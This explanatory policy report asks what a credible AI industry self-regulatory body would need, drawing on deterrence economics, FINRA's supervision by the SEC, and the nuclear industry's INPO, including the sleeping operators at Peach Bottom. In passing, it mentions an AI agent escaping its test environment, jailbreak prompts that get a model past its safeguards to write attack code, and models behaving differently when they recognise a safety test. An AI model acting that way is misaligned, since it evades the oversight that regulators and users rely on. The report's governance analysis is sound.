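# Minimum standards for credible industry self-regulation of AI: transparency, cybersecurity and information duties

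## What industry self-regulation is and why its credibility is doubted

Industry self-regulation is an arrangement in which companies in the same line of business agree to follow common rules that are written and enforced mainly by the companies themselves rather than by government. The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), a review of 23 schemes in fields such as advertising, toys and telephone services, says that joining is often voluntary but can also be required by law. Most schemes are built around a self-regulatory body, a private organisation, usually funded by industry, that sets rules for its members and checks for breaches or punishes them. American stockbrokers and the operators of American nuclear plants both have such bodies.

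Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three leading AI developers, plan to launch a self-regulatory body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Early participants will probably set norms that outlast the first version of the body (Thomas 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*), so what it needs should be considered before it opens.

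People doubt self-regulatory bodies because the companies that write the rules would have to pay more if the rules were strict.

### From pledge to public regulator

"Self-regulation" covers very different arrangements, ranging from weak to strong. At the weak end is the voluntary pledge, which nobody outside the company can enforce. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rated the pledges of frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) against six tests from political theory. The pledges failed four, including accountability. The companies defined safety, tested themselves against their own definition and interpreted the results. These are one author's ratings, and Rost says that another analyst could reasonably disagree on borderline cases.

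An industry association with rules for its members is the next step up. From 1985, the American Direct Marketing Association ran a list of people who did not want sales calls. It could punish members that ignored the list but had no power over non-members. According to the OECD, the US government judged the scheme ineffective and replaced it with a binding rule and civil penalties.

A club with outside audits goes further because someone other than its members checks compliance. The more successful schemes often use third parties in this way, according to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI models already in use, rates several verification measures as blocked under pure self-regulation, since a company's statement about itself means little unless a trusted third party confirms it. The study acknowledges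 that a consortium with accredited laboratories or independent auditors could do better. Even with outside audits, a club cannot bind companies that have not joined.

The next model is a private body with a government backstop, meaning a public authority that can approve, overrule or replace it. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises on how government should work, described this model in *The Use of Audited Self-Regulation as a Regulatory Technique* (1994). Congress or an agency gives a private organisation the power to enforce the law on its industry, and the agency keeps the power to review the organisation's decisions and to act alone. "Audited" here means that the government audits the organisation, not that an auditor visits its members. Thomas lists the usual features as compulsory membership, industry funding and a supervising agency with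 a veto. His model is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission.

Ordinary public regulation, in which a government agency writes and enforces the rules itself, is furthest from self-regulation. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes a system slightly closer to self-regulation, in which the government would license several private regulators and require each company to buy its regulation from one of them.

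### What members owe, and what the body owes

In self-regulation, some minimum standards bind the members and others bind the self-regulatory body itself. Industry plans tend to be much vaguer about the standards for the body.

The members' standards in this field impose three kinds of duty. A transparency duty requires members to publish something, such as the results of tests on whether a new model would help a novice make a biological weapon. A security duty requires them to protect systems and data. In AI, the obvious example is protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model. An information duty requires members to tell particular recipients about a problem, as when a developer must inform the self-regulatory body and a government agency that an AI agent has got out of its test environment.

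These duties can conflict. Suppose a tester finds a series of prompts that gets a model to write working attack code despite its safeguards. Customers have good reason to know about the flaw, as do rival developers whose models may share it, and secrecy would leave them exposed. But publishing the prompts would let attackers use them until the developer finds a fix.

In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, Brundage accepts that some information has to go to a smaller group than the public, and suggests outside assessment and whistleblower protection to compensate for what the public can't see. Tiered disclosure is one way to organise this. The public might learn that a serious flaw existed and when the company fixed it, the self-regulatory body and its members might also learn the technique, and cleared officials might receive anything that bears on weapons. But a company can more easily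 pass off an embarrassing result as a security secret when fewer people see it, and each additional recipient is another place from which the details could be stolen.

ACUS is still a useful starting point for the body's own standards. It asks for expertise, authority over every company in the field, unbiased procedures, a right of appeal, and the same public access to the body's regulatory records that freedom-of-information law would give to an agency's. Thomas would have independent board members outnumber industry members by two or three (FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry), and he would fund the body through a charge on companies that supply computing power, so that no single developer could threaten to withhold its fees. An AI body would also need strong security, because it would hold details of all its members' unfixed weaknesses in one place, which makes it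 a better target than any one of them.

The effective American programmes in ACUS's survey typically had organised and motivated members, clear rules that an examiner could apply objectively, and an agency with enough expertise to check the work. Programmes that the government had ended or never started lacked at least one of these. For AI, clear rules look like the hardest condition to meet. Rost notes that developers' safety policies had no common threshold for what counts as a dangerous capability.

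### The case for letting an industry do it

The usual argument for self-regulation is expertise. People who build a technology know how it fails, and they can often change a rule faster than an agency that must give notice, collect comments and defend the result in court. Mueller (2026) makes this case for private AI standards and adds that they can apply across borders more easily than national law. The OECD similarly argues that an industry code can cover transactions between countries whose governments would struggle to agree on a treaty.

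A less obvious and perhaps stronger argument for self-regulation is pay. Thomas estimates that a high-quality AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year. Congress could in theory let an agency pay that, as Thomas admits, and could also exempt it from the slower rulemaking procedures. It has never given a direct regulator this combination of privileges, though it has repeatedly set up private bodies that have them. *Governing AI Without Agencies* (Gavoor, 2026) reaches the same conclusion on legal grounds. It argues that because Congress is slow and recent Supreme Court decisions limit what agencies can do, much of the regulation of AI in the near term will be self-regulation, whether or not that is ideal.

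The OECD's cases mildly support these claims, but businesses, governments and others supplied the material, most of the schemes had no independent evaluation, and the sample left out areas where self-regulation had failed. Self-regulation isn't automatically fast either. Thomas himself thinks that a body under no pressure would serve its own interests best by writing one acceptable set of rules and then stopping.

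### Free riding, capture and delay

Companies in an industry share a reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one careless AI developer could devastate the whole industry, yet each developer has a strong incentive to cut corners because its competitors would bear most of the cost. The shared risk gives developers a reason to form a self-regulatory body, but the incentive to cut corners is a reason to doubt that members will follow its rules.

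Free riding means enjoying the reputation that a self-regulatory body confers without following its rules. A company can do this without joining, since customers may assume that it is a member and since it also escapes any law that the body helps prevent. Not every large developer wants the planned AI body. Meta's chief executive reportedly advised President Trump against it (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). A company can also free ride by joining and then ignoring the rules. King and Lenox studied this problem in the American chemical industry in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* and concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties.

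Capture occurs when a regulator's decisions come to favour the interests of those it regulates. It affects public agencies too. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) describes the usual methods, which are lobbying, hiring former regulators and shaping the wording of rules. A private body is easier to capture, and where companies merely police their own pledges, Rost argues, there is no outside regulator to capture. Large members can also capture a body at the expense of small ones. Thomas warns that established developers would want to define membership to suit themselves, so he would have the government supervisor define it. Government supervision carries its own risk, though, because a government may have aims other than safety.

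Self-regulation can also delay legislation. Companies often regulate themselves to avoid new laws, and the harm continues while legislators wait to see whether self-regulation works. In the early 1990s, American providers of pay-per-call telephone services opposed regulation and drew up their own plan for honest pricing and advertising. Meanwhile, tens of thousands of people were finding charges on their bills for services they had thought were free, and in 1992 Congress passed a law. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* finds the same trade-off in a formal model, where the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. Waiting has some value when nobody yet knows what a good rule would look like, because companies learn by trying, but it is much harder to defend when a single failure could be very large.

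### When cheating pays

All of this depends on whether a member would lose more by cheating than it would gain. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people offend when they expect to get more out of it than out of the alternatives. Applied to a company, the condition is:

chance of detection × penalty > saving from cheating

A hypothetical developer could save $50 million by skipping security work that its self-regulatory body requires. If the body detects one in five such violations, the penalty must exceed $250 million to deter the developer, because 20% of $250 million is the $50 million saved. A $100 million fine would cost the developer only $20 million on average, which is less than it saves.

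The body has several ways to change the sum, again with invented figures:

| Tools | Chance of detection | Penalty | Average cost of cheating | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine alone | 20% | $100 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Fine and audits | 50% | $100 million | $50 million | Break-even |
| Fine, audits and incident reports | 60% | $100 million | $60 million | No |
| Fine and loss of market access | 20% | $300 million | $60 million | No |

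Audits raise the first number, the chance of being caught. Incident reports from customers, staff or suppliers raise it further, in this example by exposing a fifth of the breaches that auditors miss. Loss of market access raises the penalty. It requires a gatekeeper, such as an insurer or a large customer, that can withdraw something the company needs. In the last row, this costs the cheating company another $200 million in lost business. Becker notes that people with judicial experience commonly believe the likelihood of punishment matters more than its severity, though he knew of no prominent theory that explained this. If the same is true of companies, audits are a more effective deterrent than bigger fines.

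Companies can also report their own violations. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, show that companies will do so if the penalty for reporting is slightly lower than the expected penalty for staying silent. A company facing a 20% chance of a $300 million penalty expects to lose $60 million, so it should report itself if doing so brings a guaranteed penalty of $59 million. Cheating still costs more than the $50 million it saves. Early reporting can also limit the damage.

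Members of a voluntary club can also leave, so no company will pay a fine larger than its membership is worth. If membership is worth $100 million to the developer in the example, the club has to catch more than half of all breaches to deter them, however large a fine its rulebook allows. An agreement among rivals to shut a cheat out of the market may break antitrust law, which Gavoor regards as the main legal limit on private governance.

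The formula leaves out several influences on compliance. Polinsky and Shavell point out that clearing the guilty and punishing the innocent both weaken deterrence, because each reduces the advantage of following the rules. If the body gets one case in ten wrong each way, the $250 million threshold rises to $312.5 million. Mistakes are a serious worry with AI because models can often recognise a safety test and behave differently during it. Deterrence also depends more on what a company believes about the odds of punishment than on the true odds, which is a practical reason to publish penalties. A manager who skips security work may have changed jobs before the company is fined. Some companies, however, will follow a rule because their staff think it is right.

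The largest omission is harm to everyone else. When the chance of detection is fixed, Polinsky and Shavell's basic rule sets the fine at the harm divided by that chance, so a breach that does $1 billion of damage and has a 20% chance of detection would carry a $5 billion fine. Many companies couldn't pay that. One solution is to punish the dangerous act before it causes harm, as a regulator might fine a company for a substandard chemical tank that hasn't leaked. The fine can then be smaller, because the expected harm from a bad tank is less than the harm from a spill. For AI, this means penalising poor protection of model weights before anyone steals them.

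Finally, under self-regulation the members' own body chooses the chance of detection and the penalty. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005), in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, modelled a body that polices fraud and cares only about its members' welfare. It investigates less often than customers would want. When the government threatens to enforce the rules itself, the body investigates more often, but only enough to keep the government out. Van Koten notes that some research finds settings where the body needs no oversight. AI does not look like one of them, since the people harmed may never have been customers, and a body run for its members has even less reason to consider their losses than customers' losses.

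## FINRA: the legal conditions for policing American brokers

FINRA is a private, non-profit company whose members are brokers, the firms that buy and sell shares and bonds for customers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a version for AI in July 2026, and several rivals praised the proposal (Kahn 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*).

FINRA's powers come from section 15A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1938 to let brokers form an association and register it with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets. Brokers registered one the next year, and FINRA took over its work in 2007. Membership was optional until 1983. Federal law now bars a broker from trading most securities unless it belongs to a registered association or trades only on a stock exchange of which it is a member.

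The figures below come from FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026), *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) and *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*.

| Measure | Latest figure |
|---|---|
| Member firms | About 3,200 |
| Individual brokers | More than 630,000 |
| Budgeted staff | 3,812 in 2026, down from 4,382 in 2025 |
| Budgeted operating expenses | $1,224 million in 2026 |
| Fines | $74.2 million in 2025 |
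| Restitution to customers | $17.1 million in 2025 |
| Individuals | 187 barred and 235 suspended in 2025 |
| Firms | 1 expelled and 4 suspended in 2025 |

### What section 15A requires

The U.S. Code's *Registered securities associations* sets the conditions for registration. The first is that an association must be able to make its members obey both the securities laws and its own rules, so a body with good rules but no inspectors would not qualify. It must also admit any registered broker unless the law gives it a reason to refuse, such as a past offence or a lack of competence. It can't turn a firm away for doing too little business, which makes it harder for large firms to use membership against small ones.

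Members must have fair representation in choosing the directors. The law requires only one or more directors who represent investors and the companies that issue securities and who have no connection with a broker. FINRA goes well beyond that minimum. It says 11 of its 22 board seats are for public governors, 10 for the industry and one for the chief executive. The board itself appoints the public governors. Thomas gives the number of public governors as 12, as does a press release on Business Wire, but the seats in that release add up to 23 on a board of 22.

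Other conditions protect competition. The association must divide its fees fairly, and it can't fix commissions or minimum profits, which its members, as competitors, would be tempted to do.

The conditions on discipline are the most detailed. The association must bring specific charges, notify the accused, let them defend themselves and keep a record. If it imposes a penalty, it must state in writing what the member did, which rule this broke and why the penalty is appropriate. A voluntary body could adopt all of these procedures immediately at little cost.

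Section 15A specifies much less about results. It sets no minimum number of inspections and no minimum penalty, and leaves the SEC to judge whether enforcement is good enough.

### How the SEC supervises FINRA

The U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* requires FINRA, once registered, to get the SEC's approval for most new rules. It also lets the SEC rewrite FINRA's existing rules after giving public notice.

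A recent change to the rules on day trading shows how approval works. From 2001, customers had to keep at least $25,000 in an account that allowed borrowing if they often used it to buy and sell the same security within a day. FINRA asked the public in October 2024 whether this still made sense, and its board approved a replacement in September 2025. The later dates come from the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing* (2026). FINRA filed its proposal on 29 December 2025. The SEC published it for comment on 14 January 2026 and approved an amended version on 14 April. FINRA explains that the new rule, which took effect on 4 June, drops the $25,000 minimum and bases the amount customers must hold on the risk they take during the day. Brokers will probably earn more if small investors trade more often, and FINRA also collects a fee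 on trading, so it is better that the SEC made the final decision.

The SEC took exactly 90 days from publication, the longest the law allows without formal proceedings. Formal proceedings can extend the total to 240 days. In May 2026 the SEC opened such proceedings for a FINRA proposal about brokers' outside jobs and investments. An earlier draft drew more than 200 comments, according to Mondaq's *Once a Private Securities Transaction, Now an Outside Business Activity*. If the SEC misses its deadline, the proposal counts as approved. An agency with too few experts could therefore let rules through by default, which would be a serious risk in AI.

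The SEC also reviews penalties. A punished member has 30 days to apply for review, and the SEC can uphold, reduce or cancel the penalty. In August 2026 it cancelled a fine that the largest American clearing agency, another self-regulatory body, had imposed on a defunct broker, but upheld the agency's decision to stop clearing the broker's trades, according to Law360's *SEC Scraps Broker's Fine But Backs Trade-Clearing Ban*.

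In these reviews the SEC can't make a penalty heavier, and a customer who thinks FINRA let a broker off can't use the procedure. To counter leniency, the law lets the SEC suspend or expel a member itself. If FINRA, without a reasonable excuse, fails to enforce the rules, the SEC can censure it, restrict its activities, remove its directors or revoke its registration. Revocation isn't a very credible threat, because it would leave thousands of brokers with no association to join.

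Censure has worked, however. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed from price data that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market were avoiding certain prices, which kept their profit on each trade high. Two years later the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor, which was supposed to police the dealers. It agreed to spend $100 million on better enforcement and to give people from outside the industry at least half of its board seats. Half of FINRA's board is therefore public more because of this scandal than because of section 15A, and outsiders could expose the scandal only because they had the price data.

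### From examination to expulsion

FINRA conducted 970 routine examinations in 2025, equal to about 30% of its membership, and chose the firms by risk. It also worked on more than 6,500 examinations and investigations prompted by a specific cause, such as a complaint. Examiners report their findings to the firm and send serious cases to FINRA's enforcement staff. Most firms settle. A firm that contests the charges gets a hearing, usually before one FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. It can then appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal appeals court.

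Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, challenged FINRA's enforcement powers in court. After an investigation, FINRA's staff had accused it in 2019 of taking customers' money, partly by charging $5,000 a month to keep an account open. The alleged total was more than $54.5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *Supreme Court Declines To Hear Constitutional Challenge To FINRA's Enforcement Powers*. In 2022 a hearing panel ordered Alpine expelled and told it to stop charging some of the fees. The expulsion could not take effect while Alpine appealed within FINRA. In 2023 the staff alleged that Alpine was ignoring the fee order and opened a faster proceeding, in which a single hearing officer could have expelled it immediately.

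Alpine had already sued, arguing that FINRA's whole structure was unconstitutional. Under American law, Congress can't give government power to a private body unless a public agency supervises its use. The SEC supervises FINRA, but an expelled firm might be out of business before the SEC reviewed its case. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington therefore barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before SEC review. The court did not decide most of the larger constitutional questions, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to take the case.

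FINRA has mostly won since then. In April 2026 a district judge ruled for it on seven of Alpine's eight counts, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. In the remaining count, Alpine claims a right to a jury trial, and the judge held that it would have to take that claim directly to an appeals court, Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reports. Alpine plans to appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*.

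The jury question looks like the bigger threat. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the SEC can't use in-house judges to fine people for fraud, because defendants have a right to a jury. Brokers want the same protection against FINRA. In 2026 another appeals court ruled that a brokerage owner could not escape FINRA's authority by never registering with it, but the judges also raised doubts about trials without juries, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026).

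An AI body with legal power to keep a model off the market would face the same objections, and would need a public agency that could review its decisions before they did irreversible damage. The objections would be weaker against a purely voluntary body because it would exercise no government power.

### What brokers and FINRA must publish, report and protect

Most of the transparency duties fall on FINRA. The law requires it to answer public questions about brokers through a free telephone line and a website, BrokerCheck, which shows a broker's employment history, disciplinary record and disputes with customers. FINRA also publishes its disciplinary decisions. It does not publish the results of routine examinations, so customers can learn that a firm was penalized but not that examiners thought it mediocre. Brokers can also ask arbitrators to erase a complaint from their record. After years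 of criticism that arbitrators agreed too easily, FINRA tightened the procedure in 2023. Freedom-of-information law doesn't cover FINRA, so the public has less access than ACUS wanted for such bodies.

FINRA's Rule 4530 contains the main information duty. A firm has 30 days to tell FINRA about events such as a criminal charge against one of its brokers or a customer's written complaint of theft. It must also report its own serious violations within 30 days of when it concluded, or reasonably should have concluded, that they had occurred. Without the words "reasonably should have", a firm could avoid reporting by never finishing its internal investigation. Firms also send FINRA statistics on written complaints every quarter. In 2025, FINRA referred 1,729 cases to the SEC, other regulators or law enforcement.

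Polinsky and Shavell's argument suggests that firms should pay a smaller penalty if they report their own violations. FINRA gives credit only for cooperation beyond what its rules require, so a firm gains little from making a required report. Outside advisers have recommended reforms that could make credit easier to earn, according to Law360's *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead*.

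Brokers' security duties are fairly loose. FINRA has no detailed cybersecurity rulebook and relies on SEC rules and on general duties to supervise staff and prepare for emergencies. One SEC rule, Regulation S-P, requires brokers to protect customers' personal information. A 2024 amendment also requires them to have a plan for breaches and, in most cases, to warn affected customers within 30 days. FINRA offers practical help, including FBI briefings, practice exercises and a programme to detect new patterns of attack and failures at shared suppliers. General duties can fit both a bank and a five-person firm, but an examiner will find it harder to judge whether security is "reasonable" than whether a firm has met a specific requirement.

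FINRA's own systems must meet much more specific requirements. In 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity) for institutions that the markets depend on, including stock exchanges, clearing agencies and FINRA. These institutions must keep backup systems in a different area, review their systems every year and run penetration tests at least once every three years. When FINRA has a significant outage or intrusion, it must notify the SEC immediately, follow up in writing within 24 hours and send a final report after fixing the problem. It can report minor incidents in a quarterly summary.

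Regulation SCI also requires FINRA to tell affected members promptly. FINRA may delay telling them about an intrusion if doing so would put its systems or an investigation at risk, but it must record its reasons. This is a working example of tiered disclosure. The SEC already knows about the intrusion and can ask to see the reasons, which addresses the worry that a company will pass off an embarrassment as a security secret. The general public has no right to a report.

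Strict rules make sense for FINRA because of the data it stores. It processed an average of 885 billion market events a day in 2025, and one of its subsidiaries runs a database of orders and trades in American shares and options. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to send the database customers' names, addresses and years of birth. An AI body could similarly choose not to collect details of members' unfixed weaknesses. It then couldn't leak them, but it would be less able to check the repairs.

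### Is FINRA too lenient?

Critics say that FINRA protects the firms that fund it. Kahn cites Senator Elizabeth Warren, who has repeatedly accused it of putting brokers before investors, and whistleblowers who say it did little about problem brokers at the largest firms. The makeup of FINRA's board lends some support to this criticism, since it includes the chief legal officer of Robinhood, an online brokerage group that received the biggest fine of 2025.

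None of this proves that the industry controls FINRA's decisions. Members can't stop paying without leaving the business, and their fees depend mainly on revenue, trading and the number of brokers they employ. The SEC also examines FINRA's work. FINRA has no financial reason to fine firms unfairly either, because it assumes in its budget that it will collect no fines, doesn't base staff pay on them and limits what it can spend them on.

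The complaint that FINRA's fines are too small is harder to dismiss. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. Robinhood's $26 million fine equalled about three days of the group's 2024 revenue. FINRA's total fines in 2025 came to about $23,000 per member firm. Its accounts for that year also include $150 million in surplus fees returned to members, twice what it collected in fines.

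But FINRA can also bar people from working at any brokerage, so a manager responsible for a violation can't escape the penalty by changing firms, as they could if FINRA only fined the firm. In 2025 FINRA barred 187 people and expelled only one firm, so in practice its heaviest penalty falls on individuals.

FINRA has been bringing fewer cases. Without the Robinhood fine, the 2025 total would have been 15% lower than in 2024, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*. Brian Rubin, a lawyer who helped to compile the figures, attributes the decline to the strong stock market, a fall in the number of firms and brokers, and FINRA's habit of settling problems informally. The number of firms did fall, but FINRA counted 639,723 individual brokers in 2025, after four years of growth. The totals alone don't show whether the drop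 in cases reflects better behaviour or weaker policing, but the 13% cut in budgeted staff for 2026 makes weaker policing a reasonable worry.

FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted" but labeled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 firms that seemed to deserve the label. SLCG works for law firms that handle investment disputes, so it isn't neutral, but anyone can check its count against the public records it used.

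FINRA's worst failures involved the enormous frauds of Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford, which collapsed in 2008 and 2009. Each man owned a brokerage that FINRA supervised. A review that FINRA's board commissioned found that staff had received warnings about Stanford's certificates of deposit years earlier but hadn't pursued them properly, partly because they doubted that FINRA had authority over the certificates. Madoff ran his fraud through an investment advice business that FINRA had no power to examine, though the review concluded that examiners had missed some clues.

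The SEC had wider powers and also missed Madoff's fraud, despite repeated and detailed warnings, so the two cases are weak evidence that private regulators are worse than public ones. They more strongly support the conclusion that fraud can survive in gaps between regulators' authority. An AI body that could examine only released models would have a similar gap, because it would not see what companies do with their models before release.

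### What a voluntary AI body would lack

Many of FINRA's strengths depend on the law that makes brokers join.

| FINRA's position | Likely position of a voluntary AI body |
|---|---|
| Expulsion keeps a firm out of most of the securities business | An expelled company could go on selling its models |
| Other members can't employ a barred person | An agreement among rivals not to hire someone could break antitrust law |
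| Firms must pay fees to stay in business | A member could leave, or threaten to |
| The SEC can overrule it and remove its directors | No agency could do either |
| Courts generally protect it from damages claims over its regulatory work | A punished member could sue |

The first row matters most. Expulsion from FINRA effectively shuts a firm out of the American securities markets, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025), and the threat of it makes FINRA's smaller penalties effective too. A broker pays a fine it resents because it could be expelled for refusing, whereas an AI company that refused might lose little more than some of its reputation.

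Members could still agree by contract to much of the rest, including inspections, hearings, published decisions, 30-day reports and a board with a public majority. The body could also follow Regulation SCI's timetable for its own security incidents. But each member could end its commitments by leaving.

An industry body can leave membership voluntary but give companies a strong commercial reason to join. For more than forty years brokers were free to stay out of the association, but members could deny outsiders the discounts they gave each other and deal with them only on the same terms as the general public. Section 15A expressly allows brokers to make such a rule. An AI equivalent might be cheaper computing power for members, but AI companies that agreed on this among themselves would risk an antitrust case.

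## Nuclear power and chemicals: two industries that set up their own standards after disasters

FINRA can put a broker out of business. The American nuclear and chemical industries never gave their self-regulatory bodies that power, and self-regulation had very different results in the two industries.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December the companies that ran American reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sets performance standards for nuclear plants and sends teams to inspect the plants. No law requires a company to join, but every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member. In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the American chemical industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution and safety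 that all its members had to accept.

Companies can free ride by staying out of a trade association, so it is odd for an association to impose costly rules on its members. Nash studied such codes and found them only in industries that the public and government thought untrustworthy, inherently unsafe or lacking in self-control.

### How INPO checks a plant

An INPO evaluation team includes people who work at other companies' plants. The team watches operators and maintenance crews at work, compares what it sees with INPO's written objectives, and records each weakness with a recommendation. It then presents its findings to the plant owner's chief executive. INPO also gives each plant an overall grade and makes extra visits to plants with poor grades. In the 1980s the grades ran from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst, and they now run from 1 to 4.

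Between visits, INPO monitors data from each plant, such as component condition, monthly power output and the number of unusual events. Owners can compare their reactors with the rest of the industry, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

INPO also collects reports of faults and near-accidents and sends the lessons to all its members. Three Mile Island had shown why this mattered. In 1977 a valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant of similar design, and confused the operators. Nobody effectively warned the operators at Three Mile Island, who faced the same fault 18 months later. But reports only help if people at other plants learn from them. In 1986, operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania mishandled the rods that control the reactor, and INPO's president complained that they had not been trained on similar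 mistakes elsewhere.

INPO can't fine anyone and relies mainly on embarrassment. Chief executives meet several times a year and must attend a meeting about the evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, who then chaired a large power company, said he always knew what was happening at his two reactors in Michigan but knew less about his coal plants in Ohio.

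Insurers add some financial pressure. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which insures reactor owners, would cover Peach Bottom only if INPO sent it every evaluation. Devanney, a blogger who is very critical of nuclear regulation, argues that it would be nearly impossible to insure a plant outside INPO.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can order them to shut down, backs up this system. It also relies on INPO, especially for training. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, calls INPO's checks "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

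### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1989

The best record of what INPO could and couldn't do is a letter from its president, Zack Pate, to directors of Philadelphia Electric, which ran Peach Bottom. Philadelphia Electric's president at the time, Austin, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988).

In December 1984 an INPO team found that performance at the Peach Bottom plant was declining and told the chief executive. The team noted that supervisors were unwilling to confront poor work. INPO returned a year later, sooner than usual, and gave the plant a rating of 5. Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, counts 431 shortfalls in that evaluation. INPO also found some junior operators reading unauthorised material.

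Pate wrote to the chief executive in January 1986 that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low". The company's managers were defensive, so he wrote again, sent a small team to check on progress, and went to Philadelphia for a private meeting. In June the NRC criticised management for many of the same faults. INPO evaluated the plant again that October, saw some improvement, and raised the grade to 4.

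Late in 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the shifts and make the operators more professional. The engineers complained to management about how the operators behaved, but management did not fix the problem. The engineers then went to the NRC.

The NRC received a report on 24 March 1987 that operators had been sleeping in the control room, according to its *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). A week later it gave the company 36 hours to shut down the reactor that was running, as the other was already out of service for refuelling. King and Lenox write that INPO twice revealed an assessment to the NRC and that one of these disclosures led to a shutdown. If they mean Peach Bottom, Pate's account contradicts them, because he credits the engineers.

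The company's investigators heard that operators had played video games and fought with rubber bands, and that everyone in the control room had once been asleep. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* describes the sleeping as a deliberate practice that management knew about and tolerated.

INPO had more influence after the shutdown. It rated the plant 5 again in September 1987. The company blamed the operators, but Pate told a committee of the company's board that the real problem was at headquarters. In his letter of January 1988, he called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and complained that nobody at headquarters seemed to have been held accountable for it. He also asked the company to send copies of the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the heads of the NRC. Austin resigned in February. The chief executive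 retired in April, which Three Mile Island Alert attributes directly to INPO's criticism.

In August 1988 the NRC proposed to fine Philadelphia Electric Company $1.25 million and 33 operators between $500 and $1,000 each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. The company had replaced managers from the shifts up to the chief executive, about half of them with outsiders, according to a 1989 memo filed with Stello's *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (1988). The NRC voted to let the plant restart in April 1989. The shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, roughly 200 times the proposed fine, according to an estimate in the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

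INPO had therefore identified bad management 27 months before the shutdown. It had told the right people, and NEIL was entitled to the evaluations, but the plant kept running. In Becker's terms, the chance of detection was high and the penalty was low until the NRC acted. INPO's teams also missed the worst problem, which was operators sleeping on shift. Operators presumably stay awake when evaluators are present, so only people who worked with them every night were likely to see them asleep. An AI body that relied on scheduled visits would need a safe way for staff and contractors to report what visitors miss.

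### Davis-Besse, 2002

The NRC rescued the situation at Peach Bottom. At Davis-Besse it was part of the problem.

In August 2001 the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to look for cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the reactor's lid. It wanted the most vulnerable plants to do so by the end of the year, but it let Davis-Besse run until February 2002. When workers began repairs, they found that acid from leaking coolant had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the high-pressure water. The damage had probably taken years, and neither INPO's visits nor the NRC's on-site inspectors had stopped it.

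The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to save the owner money. The reactor stayed shut for two years, and INPO sent its members a report on the corrosion. A government backstop is much less useful if the regulator misses the same problems as the private body or worries about the same costs as the companies.

### Has INPO made reactors safer?

American reactors have run far better since 1979. They produced a little over half of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, while workers' radiation doses fell steeply. Camacho writes that the country has had no nuclear accident since Three Mile Island. He also cites 1998 MIT research that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. Fewer shutdowns also save owners money. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, says that recovering from even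 a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

It is much harder to say how much of the improvement is due to INPO. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's lobby group, NEI, divides the credit among the plants' own safety culture, the NRC, INPO and new NRC rules that focus on the largest risks. Many states also opened their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s, which gave owners another reason to keep reactors running.

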